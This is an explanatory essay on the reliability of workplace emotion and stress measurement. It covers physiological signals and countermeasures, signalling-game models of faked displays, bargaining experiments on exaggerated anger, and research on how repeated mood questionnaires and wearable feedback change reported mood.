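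In their analysis, the test was also more accurate when participants were more motivated. High stakes could improve accuracy by making guilty people more afraid of the relevant questions. They could also reduce it by frightening innocent people or persuading guilty ones to get expert coaching. Similarly, an employer who ties a bonus to a stress score cannot be sure how the bonus will affect the score's accuracy, because it may change both what workers feel and how hard they try to hide it.

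### From the polygraph to the wristband

A wristband that measures stress uses some of the same signals as a polygraph, but without control questions. It typically compares a worker's readings with a fixed scale or with her own earlier readings, so some tactics that would fail on a polygraph are useful against it. Relaxing does little against a test that compares responses to different questions, but it could lower a score based on overall arousal. The lower score would be wrong only if the worker still felt as tense as before.

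A personal baseline creates another way to distort the result, much like the one on the polygraph. Suppose the program sets a worker's baseline at 40 in her first week and she later averages 55, so it reports a rise of 15. If she had deliberately made herself agitated in the first week and raised the baseline to 50, the program would report a rise of only 5. An unusually hectic first week could just as easily cause the same error by accident.

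How much control people have over a signal depends on whether they can change it directly or only through something else.

| Signal | Direct control | Indirect control | Other things that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Easy | Not needed | Talking, exercise |
| Heart-rate variability | Very little | Pace and depth of breathing | Exercise, illness, alcohol |
| Skin conductance | Very little | Effort, discomfort, exciting thoughts, breathing | Heat, movement, poor contact with the skin |
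| Pupil size | Very little | Where a person looks, mental effort | Light, some medicines |

Breathing is the easiest polygraph signal to control, and changing it can also alter heart rate and skin conductance. This is a particular problem for the many devices that treat high heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, as a sign of low stress. The heart normally speeds up as a person breathes in and slows down as she breathes out, and slow breathing makes this swing larger. A worker could therefore improve her score while still furious with a caller. The National Research Council recommends recording breathing so that examiners can recognise these effects, and a wristband program could try to estimate it too.

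Skin conductance is probably easier to raise than to lower. If so, a worker who wants to look stressed, perhaps to get lighter shifts, has an easier task than one who wants to look calm. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as with emotion, but they respond so strongly to light that a camera in an ordinary office would have trouble detecting either effect.

Brief countermeasures are less useful against long recordings. If a worker raises her heart rate by 30 beats a minute for one minute of an eight-hour shift, her average for the shift rises by only about 0.06 beats a minute, though a program that counts peaks would be easier to influence. But long recordings also include reactions to stairs, coffee and hot rooms, and the employer has no list of questions to show what caused each reaction. Motion sensors can help a program discard readings taken while she was walking, but they can't detect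 that she has had three cups of coffee.

Recording several signals at once is a sensible defence, as the 2016 experiment suggests, but a mismatch between them does not prove that someone is cheating. The National Research Council notes that signals such as heart rate and skin conductance are often only weakly related within the same person, and sometimes move in opposite directions. A worker's signals may therefore differ even if the worker has not tried to control them.

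Wristbands also let their wearers practise with feedback, as a daily webcam score would. The Council named biofeedback, in which people learn to control a bodily signal by watching it, as a possible countermeasure that researchers had not yet explored. A worker who can see her stress score on her phone could practise controlling it every day, though watching the score may also change how stressed she feels.

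An employer could instead measure people without attaching anything to them, for example by using a camera to estimate pulse from slight changes in skin colour. Hidden sensors can work, at least for breathing. Elaad and Zvi recorded breathing through sensors in the back and seat of a chair, and they cite earlier research in which the back sensor gave results similar to those from a chest belt. People are unlikely to manipulate a sensor they don't know about, but that protection is lost once they learn of it.

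## When everyone has reason to show the same emotion

If every worker knows about a sensor and has a reason to smile, a sensible manager will give less weight to a smile, and the workers may then wonder whether smiling is still worth the effort. Economists study such situations as signalling games, in which one side knows something, the other sees only what the first side shows, and each takes the other's reasoning into account. The game is in equilibrium when neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, people in different states show different things, so the observer can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they all show the same thing, and the observer learns nothing from it.

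### What makes a signal believable

In the standard model, from Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, an employer faces two kinds of applicant, worth 1 and 2 to the firm, who look alike at first. Education doesn't affect productivity, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting psychological effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting those 1.5 units raises an applicant's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for the more productive applicants, whose cost is 0.75, but not for the less productive ones, whose cost is 1.5. Education therefore separates the two groups because it costs more for people who lack the trait the employer wants.

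The same model also has pooling equilibria. Suppose half the applicants are of each kind, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Everyone then acquires 0.4 units, since even the less productive applicants spend only 0.4 to gain 0.5, so the employer can't use education to tell who is more productive. Spence concludes that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information. Smiling could become such a requirement at a call centre.

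Some affect signals, such as ratings on a mood form, take no effort to change. Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that people whose interests partly conflict with the listener's will reveal only a rough range. Suppose a manager asks workers how tired they are, and wants to give each the break she needs, which could be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. Each worker wants 6 minutes more than she needs, and minds a break that is too short as much as one that is too long. The manager can't trust exact answers, because everyone would add a few minutes. But she can rely on two vague answers if "a bit tired" earns a 9-minute break and "very tired" earns 39. A worker who needs 18 minutes wants 24, which is equally far from both. Those who need less than 18 will therefore choose the first answer, and those who need more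 will choose the second. If workers wanted 15 minutes more than they needed, no answer would be credible.

A bonus for cheerful answers creates a worse conflict, because every worker then wants the top score regardless of how she feels. If false answers took no effort and carried no penalty, the manager would learn nothing from the form about how workers feel.

People usually have some reason not to lie, though. They may dislike lying, find it takes effort, or fear getting caught. In the model in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008), nearly everyone still exaggerates. The listener expects this and discounts what people say, so an honest person would seem worse off than she is. On a happiness scale from 0 to 10, a 6 might reliably mean 4. But people near the top have no room left to exaggerate, so a 10 might mean anything from 8 upwards. In the model, stronger reasons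 not to lie shrink the group who all give the top answer but never eliminate it.

The economist Robert Frank gave a reason to expect emotional displays to be more trustworthy than answers on a form. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he argued that emotions commit people to actions that calm self-interest would not. Someone known to fly into a rage when cheated will be cheated less, even though the rage would harm them if it came. This only works if others can recognise the disposition. As Collins explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank held that emotions became signals because they are hard to fake, since people would have stopped relying on a display that anyone could copy.

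The article *Emotions as strategic signals* criticizes the game theory behind this account. It argues that Frank relies on a version of "constrained maximization", the idea that rational people can bind themselves to cooperate even when cheating would benefit them more, and that critics have refuted this idea. That criticism doesn't settle whether displays are hard to fake. Krumhuber and Manstead's students are more direct evidence against Frank on that point, because they produced supposedly unfakeable smiles for the chance of £10. His argument may also hold only for the stakes people ordinarily face, since a display that is too much trouble to fake for a neighbour's goodwill can still be worth faking every day for a bonus.

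### A worked example: paying for smiles

The following game shows how a signal can lose its meaning as the stakes rise. Suppose that 60 per cent of the call centre's workers are content, and smiling on video calls costs them nothing. The other 40 per cent are discontented and have to force a smile, at a cost that is spread evenly among them from 0 to 1. The employer knows these proportions but cannot see how anyone feels. It pays each worker the stakes, w, multiplied by the probability it assigns to her being content. It assumes that anyone who doesn't smile is discontented, so it pays her nothing.

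Call the reward for smiling R. A discontented worker smiles if her cost is less than R. Because the costs are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the fraction of discontented workers who smile is also R, up to a maximum of 1. The smilers then consist of the content workers, who are 0.6 of the staff, and the fakers, who are 0.4R. The probability that a smiler is content is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4R), so the reward must satisfy

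R = w × 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4R).

Rearranging gives 0.4R² + 0.6R − 0.6w = 0, and the positive solution is

R = (−0.6 + √(0.36 + 0.96w))/0.8.

At w = 1, for example, R is about 0.69. This formula applies until R reaches 1, at w = 1.67. Beyond that point everyone smiles and the reward is 0.6w.

| Stakes (w) | Reward for a smile (R) | Discontented workers who smile | All workers who smile | Chance that a smiler is content |
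|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9% | 64% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 40% | 76% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 69% | 87% | 69% |
| 1.67 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The employer already knew that 60 per cent of the staff were content, so at w = 1.67 and above a smile gives it no new information. It always estimates correctly how many smiles are forced, but knowing that 40 per cent of the staff are faking doesn't help it identify them.

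At w = 3, each worker earns 1.8, the same as she would earn if the employer removed the cameras and paid everyone according to the average probability of being content. The discontented workers therefore gain nothing as a group by forcing their smiles, which costs them 0.5 on average. But a worker who stopped smiling on her own would lose the whole 1.8.

#### What drives the result

Only the ratio of the stakes to the difficulty of faking matters, so an employer that switches to a signal twice as hard for every worker to fake can offer twice the reward before everyone shows it. A signal works better if some people cannot fake it for any reward. But if a tenth of the discontented workers could not fake a smile, the probability that a smiling worker is content would never fall below 62.5 per cent, which is still hardly better than a guess.

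The employer's scepticism slows the process. If the employer believed every smile and paid the full w for it, every discontented worker would smile when w = 1.

The game also assumes that workers can only smile or not smile. If content workers could also joke with callers all day, and discontented workers found this much harder, the content workers might set themselves apart again. Spence notes that such a signal must be hard enough to deter one group but easy enough for the other. The game treats workers' feelings as fixed, although a real worker may cheer herself up on purpose. It also assumes that everyone wants to look content.

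### Scores that still differ but mean less

Real programs rarely give everyone the same score. The remaining differences may mostly reflect skill at faking, though an employer may take them as a sign that the measure still works. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do with nothing to gain, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more of it. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

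Their later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, uses a simple formula for this:

x = η + mβγ.

At the call centre, x is a worker's warmth score, η is her natural warmth and γ is her gaming ability. β is the reward's sensitivity to the score, and m is how easily workers in general can manipulate the score. Suppose that natural warmth and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the score is then 1 + (mβ)², where the 1 comes from natural warmth and the (mβ)² from gaming.

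| Pressure to game (mβ) | Standard deviation of scores | Share of variance due to warmth | Correlation of score and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 10% | 0.32 |

Scores spread out as they become less informative about warmth, so the program may seem to distinguish better between workers. Scores can lose their meaning without full pooling because each score can come from many combinations of natural warmth and gaming ability. When mβ is 2, the employer cannot tell whether a score of 3 belongs to a worker with a warmth of 3 and no gaming ability or to one with a warmth of 1 and a gaming ability of 1.

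In Spence's separating equilibrium, applicants differ in a single trait, and those who have more of it always find the signal easier to send. Raising the stakes need not destroy information there, because the employer can still rank everyone correctly. In the muddled case, warmer people do not necessarily find the signal easier to send, so the natural actor described earlier can outscore a warmer colleague. The smile game has a milder version of the same problem. At w = 0.5, the discontented workers who smile are the 40 per cent who find it easiest, so the employer pays for acting talent as well as contentment.

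The damage is smaller if warm people also tend to be good at sounding warm. With a correlation of 0.5 between warmth and gaming ability, the score's correlation with warmth at mβ = 2 would be 0.76 instead of 0.45. Frankel and Kartik also note that when more observers can see people's actions, those actions can become less informative to the observers who already saw them. A supervisor who found the warmth scores useful for coaching might find them much less useful after the promotions committee began reading them.

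The best field evidence on this theory comes from exams, and it partly contradicts the usual pessimistic reading. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) examines the ENEM, a Brazilian test originally used to compare high schools. Between 2009 and 2017, federal universities adopted it for admissions, in different years in different states, so similar students took the same exam with very different stakes. Where the stakes rose, the gap between private-school and public-school students widened by about 10 per cent, probably because private schools drilled their pupils for the test. Yet the scores became better at predicting who would stay at university and graduate, with correlations roughly 10 to 30 per cent higher.

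Reyes and colleagues found that the private-school students improved across a broad range of skills, including ones useful at university. Studying for a maths exam teaches maths, and universities also want to know who is willing to study. Practising a smile, however, does little to make a worker content. Higher stakes might therefore help an employer who wants staff who can sound warm, since the score would pick out people with the talent and drive to do so, but an employer who wants to find unhappy staff cannot expect the same benefit.

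### Anger for gain

Bargaining experiments test whether people behave as these models assume. They usually study anger, because an angry person seems more likely to walk away from a poor offer. In *Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions*, Andrade and Ho (2009) tested whether people exaggerate their anger when someone is watching. According to Innovations Report's *Don't Worry, be Angry*, one player divided $10 with an anonymous partner, who had to accept any split. All the dividers kept the larger share. The partners then rated their anger on a 101-point scale, and on average it was fairly mild.

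The same pairs then divided another $10, but this time the partner could refuse, leaving both with nothing. Before the offer, the partners rated their anger again. Half of them knew that the divider would see this rating first, and this half reported significantly more anger than before. Dividers made better offers to partners who reported more anger. One participant admitted to reporting more anger "in order to be treated more fairly".

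In a further experiment, some dividers realised that their partners might be exaggerating and disregarded the ratings completely. Cheap talk theory predicts this when the person reporting has every reason to exaggerate and loses nothing by typing a higher number.

But people don't all exaggerate in the same direction. In *Communication of anger versus disappointment in bargaining*, van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues (2018) offered students 20 of 100 chips, each worth 10 cents. The students first rated their feelings without expecting anyone to see the answers, then again for the supposed opponent, who could still change the offer. When they could send only an anger rating, they raised it from an average of 43.5 to 64.2. When they could also send a disappointment rating, they raised their disappointment from 58.5 to 72.9, but their anger rose only from 38.1 to 44.1, which was not statistically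 significant. Disappointment also signals that an offer is too low, but it is less likely than anger to provoke the other side.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 19 of 39 students exaggerated their anger and 19 played it down. Individual ratings changed by an average of 13 points, but these changes largely cancelled out, so the average rating fell only from 39.7 to 37.6. An employer who saw a similarly stable average after introducing a bonus could easily conclude that nobody was gaming the score.

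These students were far from pooling. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.73 between the anger they first reported and the anger they communicated, so students who felt angrier still tended to say so. But they had little money at stake, and having rated the same feeling moments earlier may have made them reluctant to change their answers much.

Looking happy can also be a disadvantage. In the experiments in *How Is the Boss's Mood Today?*, one player divided a pot of money and the other could respond by shrinking it. Dividers were more likely to keep 75 per cent when told that the other player had just watched a funny sitcom than when told that the other player had watched a clip showing anger, apparently because they expected a cheerful person to be more forgiving. The difference disappeared when dividers learned that the other player knew what they had been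 told. A worker therefore has a reason to look less cheerful than she is if her employer uses mood readings to decide whom to ask for overtime.

### Costs, leaks and punishment

One could object that real displays remain informative because faking emotion takes effort, people do it badly, and others punish those who fake it. The evidence for this is fairly good in face-to-face bargaining, but typing a number is much easier than acting.

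*The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) compares surface acting, in which people show anger they don't feel, with deep acting, in which they make themselves feel it. One of its two experiments used videos of a person trying to buy a car. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* reports that viewers found the surface-acted anger less authentic and asked for more money than viewers of an unemotional buyer did. Viewers of the buyer who really was angry asked for the least. Côté and colleagues found that fake anger raised demands because it reduced trust, while felt anger lowered them by making the buyer seem tough. Surface acting also raised demands in the other experiment, which was conducted face to face.

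The harm can continue after the bargaining ends. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which feigning anger gained negotiators little and put them at a lasting disadvantage, an effect it calls "blowback". Feigned anger had looked more useful in earlier work, but there the anger came from a computer program or a researcher's accomplice.

These findings are compatible with Andrade and Ho's if the channel of expression matters. Their participants typed a rating to an anonymous stranger, so their voices and faces could not reveal that they were faking, and Ho warned that repeated faking might not benefit the faker. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) cites several studies in which people reliably identified inauthentic displays. But "reliably" can mean only somewhat better than chance,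 and observers of faked pain in the experiments described earlier did no better than chance. A small difference in average perceived sincerity is enough to change average prices in an experiment, but an employer could not use it to identify individual fakers.

In deep acting, a worker makes herself feel the emotion she is expected to show, so a score that registers that emotion is accurate. But the score may still mislead an employer who wants to know whether she likes her job.

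Faking is also punished only if someone reacts to it. A negotiator who distrusts an angry buyer can raise the price, but a program that counts smiles counts forced ones too. An employer could penalize smiles that look false, which would make faking riskier but would also punish sincere people whose smiles look posed. If the penalty fell equally often on content and discontented workers, it would not help distinguish them, because Spence's condition requires a signal to be more burdensome for those who lack the trait.

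So the objection shows that pooling takes higher stakes in some settings than in others, but ordinary workplace stakes could still be high enough to produce it. A test of the smile game would have to raise the stakes step by step while tracking felt emotion, and no bargaining experiment described here did that.

#### What an observer can still learn

Even when nearly everyone smiles, the few who don't may reveal how they feel. In the smile game at w = 1, about 126 of 1,000 workers don't smile, and all of them are discontented. Not smiling therefore remains a perfect sign of discontent long after smiling has become a poor sign of contentment. An employer who looked for unhappy staff among the workers who don't smile would find about a third of them.

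That certainty depends on every content worker smiling. Suppose instead that 30 of the 600 content workers never smile, because they are shy or object to smiling on command, and that the employer takes this into account. Not smiling would then no longer mark a worker as certainly unhappy, so some discontented workers would stop pretending and pooling would be incomplete. At w = 3, about 58 discontented workers would not smile, and a non-smiler would have a 34 per cent chance of being content. The employer would still learn very little from a smile, since a smiler would have a 63 per cent chance of being content.

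Missed smiles can also help distinguish content workers from those who are faking. Suppose content workers forget to smile on 5 per cent of calls and fakers on 10 per cent. One missed smile is weak evidence, but a count over 100 calls is much more informative. If misses are independent and 60 per cent of the staff are content, a worker who misses five smiles in 100 calls has an 89 per cent chance of being content, and one who misses ten has a 16 per cent chance. However, workers who learned of this rule would have a new reason to practise, and the difference between 5 and 10 per cent might not last.

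Timing can help in a similar way. If a worker started smiling twice as often in the week the bonus began, the bonus is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in her mood. Her smiles from before that week are better evidence, although they show only how she felt then.

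## How asking about mood changes reported mood

Asking people about their emotions can change their answers even if they have no reason to fake them. Suppose a university researcher asks call-centre workers about their moods several times a day and never shows the answers to their employer. Answering the same questions repeatedly may still change how the workers feel, or how they describe the same feelings.

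Psychologists call this method ecological momentary assessment (EMA). An app prompts participants to answer a short questionnaire about how they feel at that moment, then records their answers and the time. Rohde, Homan and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, asked 93 Swiss students to rate 11 statements, such as "I feel cheerful", on a slider from 1 to 7. The app prompted them ten times a day for a week and usually gave them 20 minutes to respond. The students completed 54 per cent of the scheduled questionnaires. EMA's main advantage is that people don't have to remember how they felt last week. It also produces dozens of reports per person, so researchers can compare someone's good hours with her bad ones. However, asking people more often also creates more opportunities for the questions to affect their answers.

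### Five reasons an answer can change

Suppose the worker rates her irritation at 6 on Monday and 4 on Friday, after a week of equally annoying calls.

| What happened | Example | Did her irritation change? |
|---|---|---|
| She pays more attention to her feelings | She notices irritation early and calms herself down | Yes |
| She tells feelings apart better | She realises that much of her "irritation" is tiredness | No |
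| She uses the scale differently | After one dreadful call, she saves the top ratings for calls like that | No |
| She is bored | She taps the middle of the slider without reading | No |
| Answering affects her mood directly | The questionnaire gives her a pleasant break from the phone | Yes |

Her rating is the same in all five of these cases, but what she felt changed in only two. Friday's answer is more accurate than Monday's if she has become better at telling her feelings apart, and less accurate if she has become bored. Attention can also have the opposite effect on her mood. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, suggest that attention might help people who are good at repairing a bad mood and lead others to brood.

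Some evidence suggests that people get bored with repeated questionnaires. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which extremely fast answers, a common sign of carelessness, rose from 3 to 8 per cent over 49 questionnaires. It also reports that 706 American adults answered 32 per cent faster by the end of a week, but most of that change came in the first nine prompts, which suggests practice more than boredom. People may also skip more prompts as a study goes on. If someone ignores their phone when they are angry, their average reported mood will improve because the angry moments are missing.

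The evidence on how people use the scale is more reassuring. In *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025) asked Norwegian adults how happy or sad they would feel in situations such as losing a wallet or being on a very good holiday. They then answered four mood questionnaires a day for 30 days and rated the same situations again. The median change was between 0 and 5 points on a 100-point scale. If a month of questions had made people much more sparing with high ratings, their ratings of these situations should have dropped. However, only 72 per cent of the 3,761 participants completed the final survey, and those who dropped out may have been the most bored.

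Researchers can rarely tell whether people's moods have changed or only their reports, because they have no independent measure of mood. Physical activity is easier to check. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (Toledo, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh for a week and reported their activity five times a day. Half the design used questions about the past five minutes, and half used questions about the past two hours. With the two-hour questions, reported activity drifted from the sensor's record. The published coefficients imply that by midweek it had fallen by about three minutes an hour relative to the sensor, though most of this gap then closed. With the five-minute questions, there was no evidence of drift. This is mildly encouraging for EMA, which normally uses questions about the present moment,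 but people may find it easier to report whether they are walking than whether they are content.

### Three questionnaires a day or nine

In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) tested whether asking people about their moods more often has a larger effect on those moods. They randomly assigned 313 German students to receive three or nine questionnaires a day for seven days. The three questionnaires came at the same times of day as the first, fifth and ninth of the longer schedule, so the researchers could compare moods at matching hours. The groups swapped schedules for a second week so that everyone did similar work for the same pay, but the main analysis used only the first week.

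| Outcome | Three a day | Nine a day | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden reported each evening (1 to 7) | 2.01 | 2.56 | Yes |
| Questionnaires completed | 71% | 68% | No |
| Variance in each person's mood | 0.83 | 0.75 | No |
| Rise in mood per extra point of extraversion | 0.16 | 0.21 | No |

The last row concerns whether students felt better when they had been more outgoing. Researchers often use EMA to study such relationships, and bored participants who give the same answer every time would make the relationships look weaker. Nine questionnaires a day annoyed people more but had no clear effect on the quality of their answers.

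Longer questionnaires may do more harm. In a second experiment, Hasselhorn and colleagues gave 282 students either 33 or 82 questions, three times a day for two weeks. The longer version took almost four minutes on average, and the shorter one took under two. Students given the longer version did not find it more burdensome or complete fewer questionnaires, but their reported moods varied less and were less strongly related to extraversion.

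Ottenstein and colleagues used the experiment comparing three and nine questionnaires a day to study whether students' emotional clarity, or how sure they were of what they felt, increased over the week. After rating their mood, students rated how easy this had been and how certain they were. On average, clarity rose by 0.05 points a day on a seven-point scale, or about 0.28 over the week. It rose for an estimated 65 per cent of students and fell for the rest. The rise did not differ significantly between the two groups, so three questionnaires a day may be enough to produce it.

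The experiment had no group without questionnaires, so it can't show that the questionnaires caused the rise. Students might also have found the ratings easier because they had got used to the slider, rather than because their feelings had become clearer to them. The result still matters for interpreting mood diaries, because a worker who is surer of her answers by Friday may be answering a slightly different question than she was on Monday.

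The students' average mood did not change significantly over the week in either group. Ottenstein and colleagues had expected moods to improve among people who were good at managing them and worsen among people who were not, but found no such pattern.

Most other experiments on frequency had similar results. Ottenstein and colleagues cite one that compared three, six and nine questionnaires a day and found no effect on positive or negative mood, and another that found no effect on pain. The main exception is an experiment by Conner and Reid, in which people low in depression or neuroticism became happier with frequent questions, while people high in either became happier with infrequent ones. Such opposite effects can cancel out in an average. But the later experiment found no similar split when it tested a different trait, the ability to manage moods.

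### Does a mood diary change the average mood?

Most studies find that asking people about their mood does not change the mood they report. Ottenstein and colleagues list seven studies in which negative mood did not change over time and five in which positive mood did not. They also list one in which positive mood fell, and another in which it fell only among people who had attempted suicide. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* describes earlier research in which depressed outpatients temporarily had fewer symptoms after six weeks of reporting their positive moods. Another study found no change in depressed patients who reported their symptoms instead.

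Whether repeated questions change mood matters most for people at risk of suicide, because the questions could harm them. Ottenstein and colleagues cite one study in which suicidality increased among teenagers. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* found no upward or downward trend in positive mood, negative mood or suicidal thoughts as people answered more questionnaires. On a separate scale given before and after the questionnaires, the average severity of suicidal thoughts fell slightly, from 16.4 to 15.1. The questions did not necessarily help, because people may join such a study during a bad period and improve without it.

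Randomised trials can separate the effect of monitoring from recovery that would have happened anyway. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, a meta-analysis of such trials, combined six comparisons covering 873 people with bipolar disorder. After six to 12 months, those who monitored their moods had mania scores 0.16 standard deviations lower than the others, and depression scores 0.08 lower. Both confidence intervals included zero. Monitoring may have a small benefit, but the trials give little reason to expect a large one.

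Van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)*, planned a 12-week trial that could also test whether the subject of the questions matters. One group would rate their mood and another their energy. If only the mood group's depression changed, the cause would be thinking about mood rather than being interrupted by the phone.

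### Why first answers run higher

People tend to report more anxiety and other bad feelings the first time they answer a questionnaire than they do later. Researchers noticed this decades ago, but many studies could not show whether the questionnaire or the passage of time was responsible. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues separated the two by randomly assigning people different start dates, so that on any given day they could compare beginners with people who had already answered the questions.

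Their first experiment followed American law graduates preparing for the bar exam. Graduates who began their diaries five weeks before the exam reported 0.47 standard deviations more morning anxiety on the first day than on the eighth, although the exam was a week closer by then. Others gave their first report a week after the exam, when most were on holiday. They reported morning anxiety 0.84 standard deviations higher than graduates who had been keeping diaries all along. This late group had only 23 graduates, so the exact figure is unreliable. In a second experiment, with students facing science exams, there was a difference of 0.56 standard deviations in morning anxiety but none in the evening. Over eight months of college, the differences were smaller, between 0.15 and 0.29. The effect was generally larger for negative feelings and physical symptoms than for positive feelings or hours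 of study.

First answers may be too high, or later answers may be too low. Shrout and colleagues favour the first explanation because later reports in their data rose and fell with the exam as expected, while each group's first report was above this pattern. They also consider it implausible that graduates on holiday were as anxious as they first reported.

This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. If everyone subtracted half a point from every report after the first, the later reports would still rise before the exam and fall after it, and the first would still stand out. We would need other evidence of how anxious people were to settle the matter.

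A third possibility is that both answers are accurate and the questions changed how people felt. Shrout and colleagues tested this by asking students to rate their roommates' distress. First ratings were also higher than later ones, by 0.13 standard deviations, although answering questions about a roommate should not calm the roommate. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) object in *Bias in Self-Reports* that people's own feelings can affect how they judge others, so a calmer student might also see a calmer roommate.

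Anvari and colleagues ran three experiments with 5,285 people recruited online. In the first, people answering an anxiety scale for the first time averaged 2.36 out of 5, while people who had answered it the day before averaged 2.02, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations for general positive feelings and was not significant for vigour. In another experiment, scores for symptoms of anxiety, depression and physical illness differed by about 0.12 standard deviations when people answered two weeks apart.

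The remaining experiment tested whether a first survey calms people. One group rated how serene they felt on the first day but did not see the anxiety scale until the second. On the second day, they reported no less anxiety and no more serenity than people who were new to the study, which makes a general calming effect unlikely. The experiment does not rule out that words such as "uneasy" and "on edge" make people briefly anxious the first time they read them, because both groups were reading those words for the first time.

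#### Studies that found little or nothing

Arslan, Reitz and colleagues, in *Routinely randomise the display and order of items*, analysed 57,061 diary entries by 1,259 women in a study lasting up to 70 days. The program chose at random which questions each woman saw each day, so some questions first appeared several days into the diary. Women's first answers to these questions hardly differed from their later ones, with estimated differences between −0.06 and 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Arslan and colleagues suggest that any initial elevation may come from starting a survey, not from seeing a new question.

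That is hard to reconcile with the serenity experiment, where people who had already started the survey rated their anxiety as high as newcomers did when they first saw the anxiety scale. The wording of the answer options might explain the conflict. The women rated themselves from "less than usual" to "more than usual", which gave them a personal standard from the start. People asked whether they feel anxious "extremely" or "not at all" may need a few attempts to decide what those words mean to them. No experiment described here has tested this explanation.

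*Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) compared early and later reports in seven EMA studies and found that negative mood was not reliably higher in the early ones. Its combined estimates ranged from −0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations. Anvari and colleagues point out that the studies compared the same people over time, so real changes in mood could have hidden the effect. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* did not find the effect either. However, *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that both the average answers and how much they varied differed between the first day of a diary and a week later.

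Initial elevation is therefore real in some settings, particularly for anxiety, but we can't assume it has a standard size, so an employer could not correct for it by subtracting a third of a standard deviation from every first answer.

#### What this does to before-and-after studies

Suppose the call centre gives its staff an anxiety questionnaire, runs a wellbeing course that has no effect, and repeats the questionnaire. If answers fall as they did in Anvari and colleagues' first experiment, the average anxiety score will drop from 2.36 to 2.02, and the course will seem to have worked. If the company instead introduced a stressful new shift system, the same drop could hide the anxiety it caused.

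Shrout and colleagues calculated how large the error could be. Among the science students, morning anxiety fell by 1.00 standard deviations from the day before the exam to the day after. If the day before had been their first report, the fall would have looked like 1.56. Physical symptoms fell by only 0.18, and that fall would have looked almost three times as large. A control group that answers the same questionnaires on the same dates solves much of the problem, because its answers should show the same artificial improvement.

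### When a wearable supplies the answer

Many wearables display a score for stress, sleep or readiness for the day. If a worker who is keeping a mood diary sees "high stress" on her wristband before the researcher's next prompt, she may take the score as evidence of how she feels.

Experiments show that false feedback about people's bodies can change the reactions and moods they report. In *Cognitive Effects of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1966), the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students photographs of semi-nude women while playing recordings that the students believed were their own heartbeats. The students rated the women as more attractive when the supposed heartbeat had changed. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia* (2018), Gavriloff and colleagues gave people with insomnia invented scores for the previous night's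 sleep. Those who received bad scores later reported worse mood and more fatigue than those who received good ones.

People who believe a device's report that they slept badly may worry about it all day and really feel worse. Or they may feel no different but choose an answer that agrees with the device. False feedback can also affect the body, as it did when polygraph experimenters told guilty students that the machine had caught them lying.

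Showing people a device's score before asking how they feel also makes it easy to overrate the device. Suppose a wristband's stress score is unrelated to how workers feel. Each worker sees her score before reporting her stress, and she shifts her answer by half a point for every point on the device. If true stress and the device's score both have a standard deviation of 1, the score will correlate at about 0.45 with reported stress. The maker could present this as evidence that the device works. The correlation would disappear if the workers reported their stress before seeing the score.

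Even if the false score really made workers tense, it would not be a valid measure of their tension, because the score would cause the tension instead of resulting from it.

### When a reactive measure is still valid

Reactivity does not always make a measure invalid. If keeping a mood diary helps a worker cheer up and she then reports feeling cheerful, her report is accurate. It would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how she would have felt without the diary, but not a manager who wanted to know how she feels today.

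The philosopher Rosa Runhardt goes further in *Reactivity in Measuring Depression* (2021), arguing that some reactivity is legitimate, meaning it does not make a measure less accurate, even when the questions change how people understand their own condition. Suppose the worker has always considered herself lazy. A depression questionnaire asks about lost interest and tiredness, and she begins to see her life differently, so her next score is higher. A researcher who "corrected" the score to its earlier level would overrule her about her own experience, on which she has some authority.

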